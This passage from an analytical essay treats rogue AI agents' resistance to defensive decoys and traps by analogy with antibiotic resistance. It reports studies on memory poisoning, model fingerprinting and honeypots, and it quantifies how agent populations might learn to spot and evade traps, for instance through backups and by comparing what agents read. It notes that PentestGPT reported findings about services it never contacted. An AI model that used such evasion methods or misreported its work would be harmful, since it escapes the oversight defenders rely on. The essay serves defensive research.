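Sharing speeds resistance up even more, because an agent can send a useful lesson to its neighbours instead of having to outgrow them. OpenAI's agents spread a way of cheating on their test within hours. By contrast, one resistant bacterium among a billion needs about 30 doublings to produce a billion descendants, and it may never get the chance. On the giant plate, some of the most resistant cells arose behind the advancing edge, where their relatives had already used up the food. When Baym and colleagues moved several of these cells ahead of the edge, the cells grew at doses that the leading bacteria could not survive.

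If agents can communicate, the formula for mutations also applies to discoveries. If 100 agents meet a trap and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of recognising it and warning the others, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. Every agent that receives the warning can then use it. But the attempts of exact copies aren't independent, because copies tend to misread the same evidence in the same way. A hundred copies may therefore be little better at discovering a trap than a handful. Bacteria that differ from one another would not all share a weakness like this.

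The comparison is weakest when it comes to beliefs. An antibiotic works by attaching to part of a cell, and information about the drug does not protect the cell. A trap works only if the agent misjudges what it is reading, so an agent could become resistant to a trap it has never met by reading a description of it. Lässig and colleagues distinguish people, who can predict how a pathogen will evolve and act in advance, from living systems that only respond to what has already happened. Doctors have this advantage over bacteria, but defenders might not have it over AI agents, which could also plan ahead.

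Resistance can also build more slowly when it depends on what an agent believes. A new antibiotic takes years to develop, but a defender can rewrite a false document in minutes, and an agent that has learned to distrust the old version may believe the new one.

Wariness can also create a new weakness, which Tracebit's fake security report exploited. Resistance can do the same in bacteria. Lässig and colleagues describe an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved resistance to tetracycline and, as a side effect, became more sensitive to some other drugs and less sensitive to others.

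A mutation protects a bacterium even if the cell has no information about the drug, but an agent that changes itself in response to a trap needs some evidence of what the trap was.

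## What limits how fast such agents could learn?

A good trap leaves little evidence of what went wrong. An agent that accepts a planted password and carries on gets no error message, and an agent that defenders shut down can't report anything. How fast a population of agents could learn therefore depends on how often trapped agents pass on something useful.

### Traps that give no feedback

Suppose a fraction r of trapped agents send back a usable lesson before they stop. If the captures are independent, the average number of captures before the first lesson arrives is:

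1 / r

At r = 1 per cent, this is 100 captures. Luck matters a lot, since there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 captures produce no lesson and a 5 per cent chance that 300 produce none.

The true value of r could easily be that low, because the agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and get a message out in time. If each step had a 20 per cent chance of success, r would be 0.8 per cent and the first lesson would take 125 captures on average.

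Large populations can survive these losses more easily than small ones. A population of 20 agents, about the size the laboratory worm reached, would have an 82 per cent chance of losing every member without learning anything. A population of a million would typically lose one agent in 10,000 before learning its first lesson.

Most of what an intruding agent does gives it much better feedback than decoys do. A password works or fails, and a faulty program prints an error. Agents could therefore get steadily better at breaking into machines while learning nothing about decoys. Training with a visible score, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, avoids this problem.

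An attacker may not learn much even from a visible failure. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of the 139 participants in the Tularosa study, in which professional red-teamers spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans much like real machines but on which every attack failed.

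Only one participant correctly identified any decoys. Participants who had not been told about deception tended to repeat failed attacks, and often blamed themselves or their tools. One common attack produced 3,015 failure messages in this group and about 1,100 in each of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI agents can also misreport what happened to them. When Cordeiro and colleagues ran PentestGPT against 1,008 decoys, it got stuck on 511 and never reached a verdict. In another 115 cases, it reported a finding about a service it had never contacted. An agent that saved such a report would pass on a lesson from an interaction that never happened.

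### Finding the cause

An agent that knows it has been caught still has to work out how. It may have read thousands of files, web pages and error messages by then, and the one that misled it may have looked no different from the rest.

Developers have a similar problem when their own agents fail and they look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that a single early decision can ruin a run of hundreds of steps, and that even experts may find it hard to identify that decision.

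Automated methods often pick the wrong step when locating the error behind a failure. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the right step in 46 per cent of failures in a machine-generated set and 29 per cent in a harder, hand-crafted set. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a specialised method succeeded 28 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for a model that simply read the whole record and gave its opinion. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods using a small model, and many of their guesses on the hand-crafted failures were more than 30 steps from the true error.

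These methods were applied to complete records of runs already known to have failed. A rogue agent's relatives might have no complete record and might not know that the run had failed. The failures were also the agents' own mistakes, whereas a trapped agent may have reasoned correctly from false information, leaving no reasoning error to find.

A population could do better by comparing many records. Suppose a network has 1,000 documents, one of which is a trap that catches every agent that reads it, and each agent reads a random half of them. The trap is on every victim's reading list, so one list narrows the candidates to about 500, a second to about 250, and ten to the trap and perhaps one harmless document. At r = 1 per cent, collecting ten lists would take about 1,000 captures.

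Lists of what surviving agents have read are easier to collect than caught agents' lists. They also help, because a document that a survivor has read can't be the trap. That no longer holds if defenders wait before shutting down the agents they have caught, since some apparent survivors will then have read the trap. Both comparisons also need agents that read different things. Exact copies starting from the same place tend to read similar documents, and comparing identical lists doesn't rule any documents out.

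### Changing a prompt or changing the weights

An agent that has learned a lesson can add it to a prompt with almost no effort, but changing the model's weights takes training examples, computing power and some skill.

Rogue agents might be unable to collect enough examples to learn from. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained to find decisive errors. Its developers trained it from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, on 2,500 failed runs in which the mistaken step was already marked. If learning to spot decoys took as many examples, and 1 per cent of captures produced one, a population would have to lose 250,000 agents. This is only a rough guide, because spotting decoys is a different task and might need far fewer examples. Training might also be unnecessary, since Rouxii's improved prompt required none.

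A machine that can run a model may not have enough memory to train it, because training also requires storing intermediate results and extra numbers for each weight being adjusted. Developers can reduce the memory needed by training only a small set of added weights, but training still occupies a graphics processor that the agent could otherwise use to spread. The worm never retrained its model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much memory or processor time retraining would take.

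Skill is the hardest requirement to measure. An agent has to choose examples that teach the right habit, then check that the training has not damaged anything else, such as caution, which one of Shao and colleagues' agents lost.

Agents might rarely need to retrain if Guan and colleagues are right about small models. They argue that models small enough for a single graphics processor already make decisions well enough to attack a network, and mainly lack knowledge, which the harness can supply as text. However, these models are bad at using the information they are given. They may repeat an attack that has already failed, or lose track of a password before they need it. Guan and colleagues gave the worm a structured memory to compensate, but a small model could still overlook a warning about a decoy among its other notes.

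### False lessons

An agent that learns from text can learn false things. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack on an agent's memory into three stages: the agent has to save the planted information, retrieve it later, and act on it. A true warning has to go through the same stages.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) measured each stage in AI assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each assistant used one of five memory systems and worked through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers planted one malicious instruction in something the assistant read during its first session, then did not interfere again.

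| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the instruction | Later sessions in which it retrieved the instruction | Later sessions in which the assistant acted on it | Runs with at least one such session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Most failures came after the first stage. Four of the systems saved the instruction almost every time, but the assistant usually did not act on it when it was retrieved. When Yang and colleagues had another model refine the planted text for each memory system, the share of runs with at least one success rose to between 30 and 71 per cent.

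After an assistant acted on the instruction, the memory system also sometimes saved a record of that action, which repeated the instruction. With the refined texts, 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these later copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating an instruction across several memories can make it look like established practice.

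The effect was weaker when the assistants started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory. They then acted on the instruction in at most 5 per cent of later sessions, and those using Letta never did. The same probably applies to true lessons. An agent with a long, busy history might never retrieve a warning about a decoy from among its other notes.

A saved lesson may also have little effect outside its subject. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories in three commercial assistants, succeeding in 22 to 24 of 25 attempts on each. But in their main tests, the full attack worked at most 5 per cent of the time when the later task had little to do with the memory.

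Agents that use their memories more may be easier to mislead. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on two agents succeeded 50 per cent of the time on average, and that they worked better against agents that read and wrote their memories more aggressively. A rogue agent that saved every hint about defenders' methods would learn true lessons sooner but also pick up more of what the defenders had planted.

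Sharing memories adds to the risk. In *MemPoison* (2026), false memories shifted the responses of ten undefended agents towards the attacker's goal 55 to 67 per cent of the time. False memories from other agents or software tools did more damage than those from users. Hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted on the same mistaken belief about their test.

Some demonstrations exaggerate how easy it is to corrupt an agent's memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* notes that an earlier study, which claimed to plant false memories over 95 per cent of the time, largely used idealised conditions. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) how text on one web page entered a travel assistant's memory and made it leak later conversations. Amazon, whose platform the team used, said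 that the problem was easy to mitigate. The team had left the available protections off, though a rogue agent would have to supply its own.

Agents could protect themselves by waiting for several matching reports before they believed a warning. If they required k reports, the average number of captures needed would rise to k/r, so three reports at r = 1 per cent would take 300 captures instead of 100. The extra reports would not help much against a defender who could plant three false reports as easily as one.

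### The price of suspicion

An agent can also learn to be suspicious of the wrong things. With explanations in their prompts, the models in the Rouxii study correctly identified 97 per cent of decoys and wrongly flagged a real service 0.7 per cent of the time. If d is the share of targets that are decoys, the share of alarms that are correct is:

0.97d / (0.97d + 0.007(1 − d))

| Share of targets that are decoys | Decoys flagged per 10,000 targets | Real machines flagged per 10,000 targets | Correct alarms |
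|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,940 | 56 | 97% |
| 1% | 97 | 69 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 70 | 12% |

As decoys become rarer, the agent mistakes more real machines for decoys because there are more of them, not because it gets worse at telling the two apart.

At this false-alarm rate, an agent that avoided every machine it flagged as a decoy would lose very few real targets, but its learning could suffer more. Suppose it recorded each flagged machine as an example of a decoy and looked for features the examples shared. If one target in 1,000 were a decoy, 88 per cent of the examples would be real machines, and the agent could learn to avoid features common to ordinary computers.

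The false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent is also very uncertain. It comes from one mistake in 142 judgements of a single real service, a remote login, so the true rate could plausibly be nearly 4 per cent. At that rate, only about one alarm in five would be correct if 1 per cent of targets were decoys. The case in which 20 per cent of targets are decoys resembles industrial equipment on the internet, but Cordeiro and colleagues could not measure false alarms for that equipment.

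Without the explanations, an agent's suspicions can be useless. HackingBuddy, another attack tool in the study, correctly flagged 31 of 198 remote-login decoys but also wrongly flagged 35 of 198 real remote logins, so an agent that learned from those alarms would learn nothing about decoys.

The Tularosa study shows how suspicion affected people who did not know what to look for. The researchers told about half the participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it contained decoys. One measure of progress was the average number of detected attempts to attack real machines through a well-known Windows weakness:

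| | No decoys | 50 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about deception | 3.87 | 2.90 |
| Told that there might be deception | 3.82 | 0.87 |

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that telling attackers about possible deception had no statistically significant effect when the network had no decoys, although Cordeiro and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the warning alone slowed attackers down. Some participants on the network without decoys did blame their failures on deception that did not exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy to cause much confusion, and that a real network's faults and oddities would give attackers more to be suspicious of.

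Telling participants about deception seems to have made a difference when decoys were present. Those who had been told set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. The one participant who identified some decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes, and reported that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

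However, only 11 of the participants who had been warned tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who had not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign of slower progress, but the warning might also have helped some people avoid decoys.

### What would loosen these limits

Agents could learn about decoys from published research without any of them being trapped first. The worm read published advisories while it ran and used them to break into machines through three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. An agent that could use a paper about decoys in the same way would not need reports from related agents that had been trapped, and the paper would already explain why agents get trapped. But the agent would learn only about decoys that someone had studied, and it would have to judge whether the source was genuine.

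An agent that practiced against traps it built itself would know which machines were fake, so it could count its mistakes and trace each one to a cause, which it couldn't do with real traps. But it would only meet tricks it had already thought of, and GPT-5.6's uneven results suggest that practice against a single source of attacks can leave large gaps.

Backups could raise r sharply. If agents regularly sent their records to a copy elsewhere, another agent could examine those records after one was trapped and disappeared, even if the trapped agent had noticed nothing and sent no last message. If half of all captures produced a usable lesson this way, the first lesson would take two captures on average instead of 100. The records would have to be recent, since a copy restored from before the encounter would have no information about the trap and might fall for it again. They would also preserve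 any false information that the trapped agent had believed.

More capable models might be better at finding the cause of a failure, though the evidence is thin. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, switching between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 changed results by about three percentage points, while switching methods changed them by more than 20. Better judgement would have a clearer effect on false alarms. If one target in 1,000 were a decoy, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.7 to 0.07 per cent would raise the share of alarms that were correct from 12 to 58 per cent.

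## Can defenders use deception without teaching their opponents?

Defenders have little control over how well rogue AI agents learn, but they can give the agents less to learn from by using silent traps, which record what an agent does or feed it false facts while it carries on. Visible traps stop the agent or show it something plainly out of place.

### What each kind gives away

A context bomb can stop an attack while the defender is asleep, whereas a silent alarm achieves nothing until someone responds. Tracebit called the eight minutes its ordinary decoys gained "an uncomfortably short window".

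When a trap stops an agent, the agent's records end at or near the text that stopped it, so an operator or a related agent with a backup could start investigating from the last thing the stopped agent read. A silent trap leaves records that look like those of any other attack.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues compared a visible and a disguised way of asking an attacker which AI model it ran on. They built a fake server that offered valuable passwords. One version asked for the model's name as a routine part of connecting, and two others asked through a prompt injection copied from a well-known test. Five models attacked each version three times. The routine question got the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injections got it in none of 30.

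The injections also exposed the trap. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent had noticed a machine name containing the word "trap". In all 21 remaining runs with an injection, the agent recognised the injection during the attack, and in 12 it went on to call the whole server a trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator. One thought of other agents that might reach the server and called the trap "worth flagging in the report". No agent objected to the routine question during the attack, but only nine runs with that question counted, and in two of them the agent mentioned the question when the researchers asked afterwards.

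A newer injection might have worked better than this published one. But if defenders put visible and silent traps on the same machine, an agent that notices the visible trap may stop trusting everything around it.

The defender's reaction can also reveal a silent trap. An agent that loses its access seconds after using a password has a strong clue that the password was a trap. Waiting hides the connection but gives the agent time to copy itself. Guan and colleagues' worm spread slowly enough that a defender could probably watch one of its copies for a few hours before acting, but this wouldn't be possible with an agent that copied itself every few minutes.

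### Traps that respond to the attacker

The defence in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* is designed to work without the intruder noticing. The defender's AI plans the decoys and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. Software then monitors each visitor. If a visitor touches a decoy, uses a planted password or attacks one of the predicted places, the software sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret.

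On the first set of tasks, this happened to the ARTEX attack framework after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. Its attack worked on the copy in 14 of 40 tasks, whereas without a defence it had compromised the real application in 20. An agent that recorded a success on the copy would learn something true about the application without learning about the trap. Related agents could then use the same attack on installations without the defence.

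The copy was not perfectly disguised. In seven runs, an attacker able to run code on it could see names that differed from those on the real system. The study also did not test attackers that changed their identity, which would start again as unknown visitors.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a trap that is silent at first and later makes a risky demand. It sits at a web address that ordinary users have no reason to visit. A language model tailors its replies to what the attacker has done so far and gradually makes the address look easier to break into. Once the attacker seems committed, the trap tries to get the attacker's API key, the password it uses to pay for its AI model.

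The team tested eight attack agents, each with two models and three runs per model, which makes 48 runs for each defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the attacker reached the real target | Runs in which the trap captured the attacker's key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | Not applicable |
| One fixed deceptive reply | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Varied replies, with the demand after three exchanges | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
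| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

All nine captured keys came from two of the eight agents, which also made six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented. Three other agents, all running on Anthropic's models, recognised the demand as an attempt to steal their credentials and refused. A fourth could not have complied because its design kept the key out of reach of its attack tools. The demand therefore exposed the trap to three agents without capturing their keys.

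Knowing the attacker's model could help a defender decide which traps to risk. Pasquini and colleagues identified both the model and the harness. They picked the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs, based on how it handled things like slow replies. When told to give a false name, agents did so in 92 per cent of runs, but the researchers still identified the model from its writing in 77 per cent of those runs.

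A defender could then use one trap suited to that model and keep the rest hidden. For context bombs, Tracebit suggested choosing strings that don't affect the models a company uses for its own work. Nobody has yet tested identifying a model and using a matched trap together.

### Combining traps

Doctors have tried several ways of slowing drug resistance, and the most familiar is to give several drugs at once. For traps, the benefit depends on whether the same agents escape all of them. Suppose two traps each miss 5 per cent of agents. The share that escapes both is:

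p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share that each trap misses, and ρ is the correlation between escaping one and escaping the other.

| How the escapes are related | Share that escapes both | Number out of 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent that escapes one trap falls for the other | 0% | 0 |
| Independent | 0.25% | 25 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 2.6% | About 260 |
| The same agents escape both | 5% | 500 |

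In Tracebit's October results, the outcomes for runs of the same model look strongly correlated. Astra escaped all nine deceptions in eight of its ten runs, while four of the seven models never did. If every model had been equally likely to escape them all, each would have succeeded in about two runs out of ten. A tenth deception of the same sort might do little to stop a population of agents running on Astra.

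The medical evidence is also mixed. *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance* (Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 trials with 5,054 patients. The odds of acquiring resistant bacteria were 1.23 times as high with more antibiotics as with fewer, but the plausible range was 0.68 to 2.25, so combinations could help or harm. They clearly helped against *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium (odds ratio 0.14), but the results suggest harm against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (odds ratio 3.42). Most of the trials were too small to detect even a large effect on resistance.

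Siedentop and colleagues point out that one mechanism can protect bacteria from several drugs. An agent's equivalent would be a general habit, such as distrusting anything that looks too convenient. Ten traps that depend on the same kind of gullibility might therefore be little better than one. A decoy password and a context bomb have less in common, because an agent that avoids the bomb by never refusing anything may still believe the password is real.

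### Rotation and dose

Doctors can also rotate drugs, hoping that resistance to one will fade while they use another. Siedentop and colleagues excluded trials that changed drugs in sequence, so their analysis does not cover rotation.

Rotating traps works only if agents that resist a trap do worse than others when it is absent. In the earlier calculation with Kimi and DeepSeek, five rounds with a context bomb on every target raised Kimi's share of the population from 50 to 93 per cent. Five rounds without bombs would lower it only to 82 per cent. To bring it back to 50, defenders would have to go without bombs for about 12 rounds, more than twice as long as they had used them.

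If agents had learned about the trap instead, withdrawing it for a while might achieve nothing, because a written warning lasts until the agents lose or overwrite it. Changing the trap so that the warning no longer applies would probably work better.

Another long argument in medicine is about dose. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, modelled the chance that resistance emerges in a patient as roughly:

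1 − e^(−H), where H = D + S

D is the hazard from resistant microbes that arise during treatment, and S is the hazard from those already present. A higher dose kills susceptible microbes faster, which leaves fewer of them to mutate. But susceptible microbes also keep resistant ones rare by competing with them, so killing the susceptible ones lets the resistant ones multiply. *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (Huijben, Bell and colleagues, 2013) describes the same conflict.

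In Day and Read's model, the risk is greatest at intermediate doses. The best dose is therefore either the highest the patient can tolerate or the lowest that works, depending on which effect is stronger. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) found in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient* that, in some situations, containing an infection or tumour instead of trying to eliminate it can more than double the time before treatment fails.

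Rogue agents might compete too, for example over the few machines with a suitable graphics processor. A low dose would then mean leaving gullible agents in place to keep resistant ones out. This is a poor strategy for defenders, since the gullible agents would go on attacking people. They could also learn about the traps and warn the others, which susceptible bacteria can't do.

A more useful counterpart to the high dose is to shut down all the caught agents at once. Suppose defenders catch 1,000 agents and 1 per cent of captures produce a usable warning. If they shut the agents down one at a time, the first warning will arrive after about 100 captures on average, and the other 900 agents can use it. If they use silent traps that only record the agents, and later shut down all 1,000 together, a warning can help only the agents they missed. Defenders must let known intruders keep running in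 the meantime, so this makes sense only if the intruders are doing little harm or are already confined to a copy.

### Resistance that creates a weakness

Quanta Magazine's *The New Quest to Control Evolution* explains that a cancer cell that becomes resistant to one drug may become more susceptible to another, which biologists call collateral sensitivity. The article also mentions a 2015 study that suggested giving antibiotics in a particular order to steer bacteria away from resistance. According to the article, such control has worked only in a few settings and over short periods.

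For traps, this is the case in the top row of the table above, where every agent that escapes one trap falls for the other. Tracebit's fake security report, which labelled real targets as decoys, comes closest to this case. An agent that learned to avoid anything labelled as a decoy would avoid the real targets, while one that ignored the labels would be easier to catch with ordinary decoys.

The pairing has two weak points. An agent that could tell real machines from fake ones would escape both traps. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to avoidance. In the *Say Shibboleth* experiment, the agents recognised an injection and kept attacking. A model whose refusals had been removed to defeat context bombs might be another example, if it obeyed injected instructions more readily, but this is untested.

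### Publishing traps or holding them back

Tracebit posted its context bombs on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, "for everyone's use". Organisations without a research budget can copy them. Outsiders can also check Tracebit's claims, which is useful because the company sells decoys.

Publication might also make attackers more cautious. Agents did less damage when Tracebit warned them about possible deception, but Tracebit saw no way to exploit this because defenders don't write attackers' prompts. Published research could serve as a warning if it enters the training data of the models that agents run on. However, warnings without decoys had no significant effect on people in the Tularosa study, so defenders might have to use real decoys for the warnings to work.

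The argument against publishing traps is that attackers can read about them too. ARTEX gives some idea of how fast attackers adopt what they find. Its author released it in July 2026, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* reports that both financial criminals and spies were using it by late August. The author withdrew it in October after this abuse, but people who already had copies could keep using them. Defenders likewise couldn't take back a published list of traps from attackers who had already read it.

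Defenders can publish a method and keep the individual traps private. Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" because each use makes it less effective. They therefore built a system to produce new traps, and released its code. One AI model designs a trap, several attack agents try it, and another model judges whether their behaviour reveals which model each runs on. The system then asks the attack agents whether they suspected anything and revises the design. Rogue agents could also use this system to practise, but their practice might not include the trap that a particular defender had made with it.

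The *Gingerbread House* team intends to release its decoy plans but withhold the attackers' full transcripts, which contain working attacks. The plans would give away less than Tracebit's strings do, because each plan is specific to one application and its fake values change on every run.

Holding a trap in reserve requires every defender who knows about it to leave it unused. A defender who uses it anyway gets the full benefit and bears only a small part of the loss when attackers learn about it. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of using or leaking the trap. The trap then has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for a year if there are ten holders, and almost no chance if there are 1,000.

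Wide adoption makes even ordinary secrecy harder. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has urged every head of security to set up deception within 90 days, according to Tracebit. If many of them install the same product with the same settings, an agent that learns to recognise it on one network can recognise it on all the others. The neglected Kippo honeypots had this problem for years.

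AI developers have conflicting interests. Anthropic uses honeypots for its own security, according to Tracebit, and OpenAI also recommends deception. But both companies train their models to resist prompt injection, which makes some defensive traps less effective. They have less reason to train away the refusals that context bombs trigger, although they might teach a model to distinguish a dangerous request from dangerous text that it merely comes across.

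A trap held in reserve also becomes less reliable as new models replace the ones it was tested on. Few of Tracebit's candidate strings worked in testing, so a trap that nobody has tried on current models may well fail when defenders need it. They could keep testing it in private, but they would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models.

### Traps that last only a short time

A commenter on Schneier's blog dismissed context bombs as a minor fix, and another replied that even a minor fix can lead to further progress.

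That reply is convincing when traps are quick and inexpensive to make. Planning the decoys for one application in the *Gingerbread House* study typically took 7 to 16 minutes and cost just over two dollars. Tracebit's deceptions cost nothing extra per attack, while the agent uses up resources on every false lead. If such a trap prevents break-ins for a month, defenders keep that benefit even after attackers learn to avoid it.

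Using a short-lived trap would be a mistake if it taught agents to resist other traps. The evidence on prompt injection suggests that resistance to a fixed set of tricks mostly doesn't extend to others, so defenders would usually lose only the trap they used. A visible trap is riskier, because it can expose the silent traps around it and alert an operator who had not suspected deception.

### Measures that work on agents that know about them

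An agent can defeat a trap by recognizing it. Knowing about a patch isn't enough to get around it, because the agent also needs another weakness to exploit, and there may not be one. In Ghifiardi's experiment, closing a leak stopped every theft without a decoy.

Patching fails when attackers exploit a weakness before defenders fix it. Intruders using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access within hours of choosing a target, and defenders can't patch a weakness they haven't found. This is the main argument for the isolated copy of the application in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. The copy protects the real application even from attacks that would have worked on it.

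That defence works only if the agent makes a revealing move, but the agent doesn't have to stay fooled. An agent that recognised the copy would still be stuck there until it returned under another identity. Blocking the agent might protect the application equally well, and the study did not compare the two. The copy's likely advantage is that the agent may not realise it has to try something else, as it would if it were blocked.

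Revoking a password also works against agents that know about this defense. Defenders first have to learn that an intruder has the password, and a silent decoy helps them do that. If the attacker uses a commercial AI provider, a key captured by a trap like AgentTrap could help the provider find and close the attacker's account.

Disconnecting a machine stops everything running on it, including any legitimate work. To stop all the agents, though, defenders have to find every machine the agents are using. A single overlooked agent was enough to restart Guan and colleagues' worm. A trap held in reserve could be most valuable when only a few agents are left, because defenders would then have a good chance of catching them all before any could pass on a warning.
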